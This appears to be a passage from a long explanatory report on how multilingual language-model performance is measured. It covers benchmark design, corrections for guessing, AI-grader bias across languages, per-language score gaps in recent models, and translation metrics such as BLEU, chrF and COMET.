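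The English questions were meant to avoid anything specific to one culture, but some still couldn't be translated. One question depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, and at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west. Native speakers caught these problems because they checked every translation. Unchecked machine translation would have left the faulty questions in the test, and models would have lost points on them.

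On a test with about 100 questions per language, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages may also be due to chance.

### Changing only the passage

In both of these designs, the model has to understand the question in the language being tested. Da Silva and Eicher instead changed only the language of the article that the model had to read, and kept the question, the expected answer and the model's reply in English. This isolates reading comprehension, because the model doesn't have to write in Swahili, but it also means that the design can't measure how well the model writes in Swahili.

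One study used professional translations of 150 articles and scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the expected answer. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 lower with articles in the 16 lower-resource languages, a drop of 17%. Even with Portuguese articles, the average was 0.061 lower than with English ones.

The scoring may exaggerate these gaps. A model that reads an English article can copy the exact words of the expected answer, while a model that reads a Portuguese one has to translate and may pick a synonym. That would also explain why the largest gaps were on questions that only required finding or rearranging information in the article. Human raters did prefer the replies based on higher-resource languages, in 61.6% of the comparisons where they had a preference, so the gap is probably not just an effect of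 the scoring. But the raters agreed poorly on how good individual replies were.

### Adjusting for guesses

The size of a gap depends on how the scores are expressed. In the opening example, the Swahili score is 75% of the English one. But if every question has four choices, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% by guessing. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

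This gives 73% for English and 47% for Swahili, so the Swahili score is now only 64% of the English one. The same raw scores mean different things on different kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Chance level | English, corrected | Swahili, corrected | Swahili as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 0% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Four choices | 25% | 73% | 47% | 64% |
| Two choices | 50% | 60% | 20% | 33% |

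Correcting for guessing matters for Global PIQA because its native questions have two choices and its translated ones have four. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the native ones. Correction changes these scores to 89% and 44%, widening the gap from 20 points to 45. In Isoko, a Nigerian language, the best scores were 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the native ones, or 47% and 92% after correction. The native sets vary in difficulty, so these differences don't prove that models know Isoko culture better than Lingala culture.

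The formula assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or guesses at random, but it may be able to rule out one or two options. Ratios are also not very informative when scores are high. A model that scores 95% in English and 90% in Swahili has a corrected ratio of 93%, but it makes twice as many mistakes in Swahili.

### Combining results from different tests

Few tests cover the same languages, so a language's average score depends on which tests happen to include it. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect with a statistical model. It treats the score *s* of model *m* on test *t* in language ℓ as a sum:

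*s*(ℓ, *t*, *m*) = μ + α(ℓ) + β(*t*) + *u*(*m*) + ε

Here μ is a baseline, α is the effect of the language, β the effect of the test, *u* the effect of the model, and ε whatever is left over. Fitting the formula to a large set of published scores gives an estimate of each effect. The score that a typical model would get on a given test in a given language, which Hu and colleagues call the performance potential, is then:

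*PP*(ℓ, *t*) = μ + α(ℓ) + β(*t*)

Language potential is the same quantity for a test of average difficulty:

*LP*(ℓ) = μ + α(ℓ) + average of β over all tests

The performance realisation ratio compares a model's actual score with the typical one:

*PRR*(ℓ, *t*, *m*) = *s*(ℓ, *t*, *m*) / *PP*(ℓ, *t*)

Suppose a typical model scores 80 on a test in English and 50 in Swahili. If another model scores 84 and 60, the ratios of its scores to the typical ones are 1.05 and 1.2. It still does 24 points worse in Swahili, but its lead over the typical model is larger in Swahili than in English. Hu and colleagues measure how evenly a model performs by dividing the standard deviation of its ratios across languages and tests by their mean.

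The method was tested on 1,364 scores published in 2023, covering 13 models and variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole ranked among the top ten languages by simple average because the only dataset that included it was XCOPA, on which most models do well. It ranked 34th by language potential. Some older models, such as multilingual BERT, scored lower than GPT-4 but performed more evenly across languages.

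Language potential is useful for comparing languages, but the evenness measure can mislead. If every model is bad at Swahili, the typical score is low, so a model that is just as bad gets a ratio of 1 and counts as perfectly even, despite a large gap between languages. Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately because they define fairness as doing as well in each language as current resources allow. The formula also assumes that a test is equally hard in every language once the general effect of the language is removed, which they acknowledge may not be true.

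### Why perplexity doesn't compare

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, the −log *p* used in pretraining, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

Suppose two models assign a sentence the same probability, so each gives it a total penalty of 40. One tokenizer cuts the sentence into 10 tokens, so the average penalty is 4 and the perplexity is about 55. The other cuts it into 20 tokens, so the average is 2 and the perplexity is about 7. The second model looks far better only because its tokens are shorter. Perplexity is skewed in the same way between languages when a single tokenizer cuts one of them into smaller pieces, since the end of a word is often easy to guess from its beginning.

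In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring per character or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) instead. Measuring per character works for comparing models in one language but not for comparing Chinese with English, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. To compare languages, it is better to add up the penalty over whole sentences that have the same meaning in each.

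### Leaked questions and missing human scores

A model can also score well because it saw the test during training, as mT0 probably did with Flores sentences. Romanou and colleagues took 39.8% of the original INCLUDE from tests that other researchers had already published, so models may well have trained on some of it. This distorts comparisons between languages when models have seen more of the test in one language than in another. The English MMLU has been online since 2020, several years longer than its Shona translation. If models have memorised some of the English answers, the gap between English and Shona will look larger than it is.

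To check whether memorised English articles caused the gap, da Silva and Eicher looked separately at articles published after each model's stated training cut-off. The gap was slightly larger for those articles, so memorisation probably didn't cause it. The check isn't conclusive, because developers' stated cut-off dates don't establish exactly what a model was trained on.

Multilingual tests also rarely report how well fluent speakers do on the same questions. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a model's score of 70% in Urhobo means that the model is weak or that the questions are confusing. Checking the questions helps, but a reviewer who can see the intended answer may not notice that another answer is equally reasonable.

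### AI graders that favour some languages

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model writes, so researchers often use another model to grade longer answers. Some graders are ordinary chatbots told to give a score from 1 to 5. Others are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to output a single number for each response.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested whether such graders treat languages equally. They had four chatbots and four reward models score the same 400 or so responses in 23 languages, using human translations. They used only responses that people had judged the worse of a pair, because good responses would have bunched near the top of the scale.

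The graders were more lenient in languages with less text on the web. The chatbots gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest. Among reward models, a language's score had a linear correlation of −0.58 and a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of Common Crawl pages. The paper's summary of results presents these figures as the range for all eight graders, but its main text reports them for the reward models alone and describes the pattern among chatbots as weaker.

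These differences matter when developers accept every response above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of all responses passed, and found that acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, apparently averaged over the four reward models. On a set of safety questions, one of the models accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

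The usual check on a grader doesn't reveal this bias. It measures how often the grader scores the better of two responses higher. If both are in Hindi, both get the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which one scores higher. Zhou and colleagues write that the graders stayed above 90% on this check, but their detailed results show averages between 80% and 91%.

The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, where acceptance differed by 14 to 33 points. Both models, which the paper calls frontier models, date from 2025 and neither was the largest in its family, so it is unclear whether today's strongest models share the bias. All 23 languages are mid- or high-resource, so the study has no results for low-resource languages like Swahili or Yoruba.

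Zhou and colleagues suspect that graders become more generous when they are unsure. They found that scores rose with the total penalty that the underlying model gave a response. However, some of their penalties look wrong. The reported average for a Llama model with a vocabulary of some 128,000 tokens is about 33 per token, while guessing evenly among all of them would give only 11.8. The average was also nearly the same in every language, so the total mostly reflects how many tokens each language needs. Other measures of uncertainty, such as how much a grader's repeated judgments differed, did support their suspicion. Translators may also have tidied up the bad English responses, which could help explain why English scored so low, but not why the other languages differed from one another.

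Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several in which graders gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages. In the paper's own experiments, graders chose between an English answer and one in another language, and most favoured the English one when the question was in English. A grader may well be lenient when scoring Hindi answers alone and still prefer English when comparing the two.

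### Which results are in doubt

The bias mainly affects studies that compare average AI-grader scores between languages. For example, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) uses an AI grader to compare the quality of advice in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. In the July study, Hindi and Hebrew were among the languages graders favoured most, so similar scores in English and Hindi could hide worse advice in Hindi. Safety tests that apply one cut-off to every language have the same problem, and leaderboards that combine languages may have it too. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) recommends checking that a grader gives the same verdict when an answer is translated or paraphrased.

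Researchers can partly correct the scores by subtracting each language's average bonus. In the July study, this cut the average difference in acceptance from 33.4 points to 11.6. But they have to measure the bonus on translations of the same responses, because if they used a model's own answers in each language, they would also subtract any real difference in quality.

Comparing two models in the same language is safer, since both get roughly the same bonus. Global MMLU, INCLUDE and Global PIQA don't depend on AI graders, because a simple program checks each answer against the key.

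## How much does performance still vary with language?

The strongest commercial models now answer exam questions almost as well in Swahili or Yoruba as in English. Cheaper models still lose some accuracy in those languages. Open-weight models can score more than a third lower in a language like Irish than in English. Irish is an official language of the European Union but has little text online. Few tests include any of the roughly 2,400 languages with even less online text.

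### Exam questions

In early 2025, even leading models performed clearly worse in some languages than in others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released that February, reached 98% of its English score in Spanish but only 77% in Yoruba. These figures come from the October 2025 version of *Multilingual support*, an Anthropic web page for software developers. The current version gives the same measure for the company's present models, from Fable 5.2, the most capable, to Haiku 5.5, the smallest. Each number below is a percentage of the same model's English score.

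| Language | Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 97.6 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 95.3 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Arabic | 95.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 94.2 | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 92.4 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 76.7 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

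Every model scores lowest in Yoruba. Sonnet 5.5 scores 6% lower in Yoruba than in English, while its predecessor from early 2025 scored 23% lower.

The comparison with the older model is rough. Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages for OpenAI, and tested the newer models on Global MMLU. The Yoruba and Swahili questions may hardly differ between the two, because Global MMLU takes ten of its languages from the OpenAI set. The settings differ more, because all these models reasoned before answering but the newer ones ran at the highest effort setting, which may help most in the languages where they perform worst.

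A model can score a high percentage of its English result in another language and still make many more mistakes, but Anthropic's page doesn't give the English scores needed to count them. If Fable 5.2 got 95% in English, it got about 93.6% in Yoruba, which means over a quarter more mistakes. If Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model, got 90% in English, it got about 78% in Yoruba and made more than twice as many mistakes, a difference users would notice.

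The smallest differences in the table mean little because Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer. These exclusions removed up to 1.7% of the questions behind any one score, while Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba is only 1.5%.

The table on Anthropic's page covers only 15 of Global MMLU's 42 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across all 42, compared with 89.0% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. A high average can include much lower scores in a few languages. For example, a model that scored 96% in 37 languages and 79% in the other five would also average 94%.

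Fable 5.1 also averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia and Punjabi. That is useful evidence because a model could do well on Global MMLU's translated questions while knowing little about India.

Google's models were at about the same level by the spring of 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent test on a shortened Global MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with an average of 93.2% over 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 92.7% without reasoning before it answered.

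### Dialogue games in 30 languages

In most exam benchmarks, the model answers each question once. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) is a large example, with the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. But people usually use chatbots over several turns, and AI agents have to plan, act and react to what happens. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to these uses in *Language Equality has a Price*, by having nine models play 14 games with copies of themselves.

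In Taboo, for instance, one copy of the model describes a word without using any of the words on a forbidden list, and the other copy guesses it. Other games involve negotiating over objects or finding a way through a map. The instructions and moves are all in the language under test, and a program enforces the rules, so the scores don't depend on an AI grader. A model's score is the share of games it finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by its average quality in those games, out of 100. A model that finishes 90% of its games with an average quality of 80 gets 72.

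The 30 languages are the 24 official languages of the European Union plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. The table shows two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and three of the seven open-weight ones.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| Chinese | 91.3 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 50.7 |
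| Spanish | 85.2 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 45.1 |
| Romanian | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 50.3 | 36.0 |
| Latvian | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 32.7 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 12.3 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 19.3 |

Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 30 languages. The lead was smallest in Chinese, where Opus 4.8 was less than 3 points ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and largest in Irish, at 36 points. All seven open-weight models did worst in either Irish or Maltese.

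Across all nine models, the median result in a language other than English was 10% below the English result, and the games cost 31% more to run. The 10% figure doesn't describe any of the models very well. Based on the paper's scores, GPT-5.4's median was about 1% below its English score, Opus 4.8's was 5% below, and Mistral Large 3's was 23% below.

GPT-5.4 scored higher in eight other languages, including Finnish, Italian and Maltese, than in English. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and warn against reading anything into small differences, so these results show only that any remaining gap is too small for this test to detect, not that GPT-5.4 is better at Maltese than at English. The commercial models in the INCLUDE-2.0 study also did better in other languages than in English, though faulty English translations may explain that result.

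Some of the low scores probably come from flaws in the games. Both commercial models did worse in Spanish and Romanian than in Latvian, and a lack of Spanish text can't explain the Spanish result. GPT-5.2 translated the game files and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them, but native speakers checked only six languages, which didn't include Spanish or Romanian. Hakimov and colleagues report that models completed almost no episodes of a few games in certain languages, apparently because the program couldn't read the answers. One unplayable game out of 14 lowers a model's completion rate by 7 points.

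Models closely related to the two winning models translated the instructions, which may have made the instructions slightly easier for those two to follow. That can't explain much of their lead, because they were also well ahead in English, which needed no translation.

### Medical questions

*HealMed* (2026) tests whether models can use medical knowledge in nine languages. It has 1,000 items per language, taken from English versions of existing medical tests, and two bilingual medical experts corrected each translation. In most items, the model answers a multiple-choice exam question or decides whether one medical statement follows from another. The HealMed team tested 14 models and compared their performance in six higher-resource languages with their performance in three lower-resource ones, Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

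In the lower-resource languages, the five commercial models averaged between 79.0% and 84.0%, and none of the other nine got above 60.0%. The commercial models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in these languages than in the higher-resource ones. Three models specialised in medicine scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower, so extra medical training had not made them reliable outside the main languages.

Thai accounted for little of these losses. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, compared with 6.5 points lower in Chinese, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Nine of the models lost at least 20 points in Zulu, and these were probably the nine non-commercial models.

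Age explains only part of the contrast between commercial and open-weight models. The open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, date from 2024 and early 2025, while four of the five commercial ones are newer. But the fifth, OpenAI's o4-mini, came out in the same month as Qwen3 and still averaged at least 79% in the lower-resource group.

The experts' corrections to the machine translations also changed accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, raising it on some tests and lowering it on others. The commercial models' gaps are no larger than that, so the wording of the questions could explain part of them.

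The HealMed team also had ten models write answers in their own words and used an AI grader to score them from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash got 3.93 in both. The other eight models all did worse in the lower-resource group, by as much as 1.38 points.

| Share of answers, all ten models | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
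| Overall score below 3 | 47% | 60% |
| Wrong medical terms | 50% | 64% |
| Serious problems with fluency | 40% | 53% |
| Wrong language, or a mixture of languages | 17% | 31% |
| Low score for safety | 17% | 23% |

In English, 10% of the answers scored below 3. Most of the problems were wrong terms or clumsy sentences, and unsafe answers were much less common. But an answer that uses the wrong word for a drug or a symptom can harm a patient even if the advice is sound. AI graders can also be too generous in languages with less text, so the real gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

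### Reading a passage

The medical tests combine reading, knowledge and, in the open questions, writing. Da Silva and Eicher isolated reading by changing only the language of the article. They report two main figures for the drop in score, 0.077 and 0.016, where a perfect answer scores 1.

The 0.077 is the unweighted average drop from English across 16 languages. Subtracting the drop that also occurs with Portuguese articles leaves 0.016, which is only 3.5% of the English score. On these figures, most of the loss comes from reading an article in any language other than English, and a shortage of text adds fairly little.

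If Portuguese scores lower mainly because the scoring rewards words copied from an English article, 0.016 is the better estimate of how much understanding the models lose in the 16 languages, but if the models understand Portuguese less well, the better estimate is 0.077.

Both figures come from questions that an AI model generated from the English articles, and they may be too low for other kinds of question. All five models had a gap on the generated questions, but the gap was about twice as large, at 0.152, on questions that people had written for readers of the same articles.

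The articles come from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, which has professional translations into languages that hardly any other publisher serves, such as Fon and Aymara. Religious writing makes up much of the online text in many small languages, so models may understand these articles better than they would a contract or a news report. The languages ranked in a similar order on Flores sentences, though, with a rank correlation of about 0.79.

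### Grammar in 101 languages

The gap is widest in the test that covers the most languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested the largest model from each of six open-weight families on about 121,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" do in English. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and guessing would get 50%. Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl.

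They also compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with post-trained models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and give answers people like. The figures below are averages over the six families. The last column shows how much of the base model's lead over guessing disappears after post-training.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | Base | Post-trained | Lead lost |
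|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The two best base models, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, scored almost 99% in the top group. In the bottom group, all the models averaged between 61% and 69%, so they could only weakly distinguish correct sentences from incorrect ones. Scores for individual languages in that group varied a lot. The group includes Gothic, Hittite and other languages that nobody speaks any more, and poor performance in those languages doesn't harm a living community.

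Post-training lowered accuracy in every group. The bottom group lost the fewest percentage points, but only because its models' accuracy was little above chance to begin with. As a share of accuracy above chance, its loss was more than twice the top group's. Chen and Jumelet link this to the post-training examples, which are mostly in high-resource languages. The format may also contribute, because they scored the post-trained models' sentences inside a chat layout, where a sentence on its own is unusual.

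Models do worse when asked which sentence is right than when scored on which sentence they give the higher probability. When Chen and Jumelet had post-trained models reply with "1" or "2", the models averaged 70% across all the languages, compared with 78% when scored by probability. The difference depended mostly on the model family. Gemma 4 got 82% when asked, and Llama 3 got 57%.

This test covers agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, which is a small part of grammar. It also includes no commercial models, so it can't show whether the ones that do well in Yoruba and Maltese also handle Abkhaz grammar well.

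### Which models and languages have the largest gaps

Whether a model is commercial predicts its language gap better than its number of parameters does. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, yet it averaged 40.5 in the dialogue games, below Gemma 4 with 26 billion (50.3) and Qwen3.6 with 35 billion (46.9). In HealMed, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion were both about 65% accurate overall, but Gemma lost 9.7 points in the lower-resource languages and Qwen lost 26.8.

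Size may still matter among models that one company trains in similar ways. In Anthropic's models, the performance gaps between languages widen steadily from Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. But the company doesn't publish its models' sizes, and the bigger models may also have been trained differently.

The amount of web text in a language predicted how well the open-weight models played in it, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For the two commercial models, the correlation was close to zero. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is possible, but that public web pages alone can't provide it. The Maltese and Latvian scores are good evidence that equal performance is possible. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.4 scored near the top of the scale in most languages, and faulty games probably caused several of its low scores.

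DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception among the open-weight models, scoring almost as well in Maltese as in English. GLM-5.2 scored 20 points lower in Maltese than in English. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 27 points in Irish, so an open-weight model that handles one small language well may not manage another.

The labels "high-resource" and "low-resource" are too coarse to predict individual results. Swahili and Zulu are both in class 2 of the scale by Joshi and colleagues, but the average medical loss in Zulu was almost twice that in Swahili. Irish and Maltese are also in class 2, so much of the evidence about low-resource languages comes from a class of only 19 languages, all with at least some labelled data. The 2,413 languages in classes 0 and 1 appear mainly in the reading and grammar tests.

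### Is the gap shrinking?

The gap on exam questions has shrunk quickly in Anthropic's models, especially in 2026. An intermediate version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* includes figures for the late-2025 models, so we can follow two product lines through three generations. The numbers are again percentages of the English score.

| Model line and language | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
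|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, Swahili | 84 | 91 | 97 |
| Sonnet, Yoruba | 65 | 80 | 94 |
| Haiku, Swahili | 65 | 78 | 94 |
| Haiku, Yoruba | 46 | 53 | 87 |

Haiku was barely usable in Yoruba until recently. For the 2024 version, a score of 80% in English would correspond to about 37% in Yoruba, where guessing among four choices gives 25%. The 2024 versions already wrote out their reasoning step by step. Later versions also had extended thinking, a separate and longer stage of reasoning before the answer, which probably accounts for some of the progress. But Haiku's biggest improvement came between two versions that both had extended thinking.

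OpenAI made less visible progress in 2025. Slator's trade-press article *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* compares the scores OpenAI published for GPT-5 and its earlier model o3. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly higher than o3 in Swahili, Yoruba, Bengali, Hindi and several East Asian languages, and slightly lower in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish. That would narrow the gap between languages a little, partly because scores fell in stronger languages.

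Open-weight models have improved more slowly on grammar. Between Qwen 3 (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026), the base model's accuracy rose from 81% to 86% in languages like Gujarati and Welsh, and from 63% to 66% in the group with the least text. Gemma's base models gained about 2 points in each of these groups between versions 3 and 4. But post-training lowered accuracy far more in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3, and the finished Gemma 4 scored 77% in the Gujarati and Welsh group, 4 points below the finished Gemma 3.

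## How well do AI systems translate, and how is translation scored?

The best language models now translate between widely written languages about as well as professional translators, according to other professionals' ratings. They do worse when translating into languages with less text, such as Icelandic or Fijian, and the scores for those languages are less reliable. The oldest automatic scores measure how much of a translation's wording matches a human translation. Researchers now also score translations with chatbots and with programs trained to imitate human raters, and they test models by having them translate a text into another language and back.

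### Counting matching words

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, compares a system's output with a reference translation by a person. Suppose the reference is "The doctor gave the child a small glass of water" and a system writes "The doctor gave the child a little glass of water".

BLEU first counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. Here 9 of the 10 single words match, 7 of the 9 pairs, 5 of the 8 runs of three and 3 of the 7 runs of four. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

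(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) = 0.66

The last step penalises short outputs. If the output has fewer words (*c*) than the reference (*r*), BLEU multiplies the result by *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*). Both sentences have ten words here, so the score stays at 0.66, usually written as 66. An output of just "The doctor gave the child" would match perfectly but score only 37, because it is half as long as the reference.

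Now suppose another system writes "a small glass of wine". It scores 88, because a wrong word at the end of a sentence breaks fewer runs of matching words than a harmless synonym in the middle. Researchers therefore pool the counts over a whole test set rather than relying on BLEU for single sentences.

BLEU also depends on word boundaries, which Thai and Japanese don't mark with spaces. spBLEU, the score used for BLOOM's translations, applies the same formula to tokens from one tokenizer shared by all languages. But that tokenizer splits some languages into smaller pieces than others, which affects how easily runs of four tokens match.

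chrF counts runs of one to six characters instead of words. It calculates *P*, the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and *R*, the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, and combines them:

chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

chrF gives *R* more weight than *P*, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. Counting characters helps in languages where words have many endings. If the reference has the Finnish word *talosta* ("out of the house") and the system writes *talossa* ("in the house"), BLEU gives no credit for the word, while chrF gives it about 49 out of 100. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

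### Metrics that learn from human ratings

COMET, developed at the translation company Unbabel, is a neural network that takes the source text, the output and the reference and predicts the score a person would give. Its developers started from XLM-R, Facebook's model for 100 languages, and trained it further on human ratings of earlier translations. It can treat "little" and "small" as near equivalents because XLM-R has learned that they occur in similar contexts. Google's MetricX works similarly but predicts the amount of error, so lower scores are better. Both have versions that work without a reference. Since 2023, researchers have also asked chatbots to grade translations, often with a set of prompts called GEMBA.

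WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, checks such metrics against human ratings. The table shows part of its 2026 check, which covered eight translation directions, as reported in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026). The first column of numbers shows how well each metric agrees with people about different translations of the same passage, and the second shows how well it agrees with them about which systems are better. In both, 1 means perfect agreement.

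| Metric | Method | Passages | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Chatbot, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET (2022 version) | Trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Runs of characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Runs of tokens | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | Larger, newer COMET | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | COMET without a reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The chatbot unsurprisingly did best, but chrF did about as well as COMET and better than the newer xCOMET. The references may have helped chrF. WMT (2026) told participants that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected and checked. If the best systems tend to use similar wording, matching such a reference is a better sign of quality than matching an independent human translation.

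Learned metrics have also become less informative because developers train their systems to score well on them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tencent trained its entry Shy-hunyuan-MT using xCOMET and a chatbot judge as the reward. The system came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of 16 translation directions, but human raters put it joint first in only two. For Egyptian Arabic, the raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and the metrics didn't penalise that.

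All these methods are weakest in languages with little data. BLEU and chrF need good references, which are expensive where few professional translators work. COMET needs human ratings for training, and XLM-R, the model it is built on, does not include Maasai or Bhojpuri among its 100 languages. Kocmi and colleagues used only chrF++ to rank systems automatically in those two languages, because nobody had shown that the learned metrics or chatbot judges worked there. Burkert and colleagues point out that a chatbot judge must be at least as good in a language as the model it is grading, and there may be no such judge for a strong model in a small language.

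### From 100 languages to 1,600

Early multilingual translation systems learned mostly from texts paired with English, so they often had to go through English to translate between other languages, such as French and Chinese. Facebook's M2M-100, released in October 2020, learned to translate directly between 100 languages. Its developers trained it on 7.5 billion sentence pairs collected from the web.

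Meta followed it in July 2022 with No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which covered 200 languages. Many of these had no standard translation test, so the project expanded Flores-101, the test used for BLOOM, into FLORES-200. The new test has about 3,000 professionally translated sentences per language and can be used to test any of roughly 40,000 translation directions.

Training text was also scarce, so Meta used mining and back-translation to get more. In mining, a program turns every sentence in a large web crawl into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have the same meaning, whatever their language. It then pairs up the closest matches. In back-translation, an existing model translates real text in, say, Igbo into English, and the new model learns to produce the original Igbo from that English. The new model therefore learns to write Igbo from real examples, even if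 the machine-made English contains mistakes.

Meta reported that NLLB's BLEU scores were on average 44% higher than those of the best earlier systems. This gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 15 to about 22, which is still poor.

Machine translation covers a growing number of languages. Google Translate reached 243 in June 2024, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends coverage to 1,600, including Machame, a language of Tanzania. But covering a language doesn't guarantee usable translations, as BLOOM's results in Yoruba showed.

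### How people rate translations at WMT

The machine translation conference WMT has run a translation contest since 2006. For the 2025 contest, the organisers collected recent news, social media threads, fiction and video transcripts, including about 37,000 words in English. They used a program to predict which news, social media threads and transcripts would be hard to translate, and kept the hardest. They then used automatic metrics to choose about 18 of the 60 systems in each translation direction for people to rate.

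For most translation directions, the raters used Error Span Annotation. They saw a passage within its document, marked each error as minor or major, and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes people less likely to overlook them when they choose a score. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the raters used the older Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In MQM, raters also label each error's type, and a formula calculates the score from the types and severities.

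Human ratings are far from exact. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points. At WMT, a researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian ratings found nonexistent words that no rater had marked. Some raters had also heavily penalised translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, with scores ranging from 10 to 90.

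### Language models against dedicated systems

General-purpose language models took the lead at WMT in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine translation directions (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint-best machine system in 14 of 16 directions. The table compares Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a public translation service that WMT keeps anonymous, a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, and professional translators.

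| From English into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Online service | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
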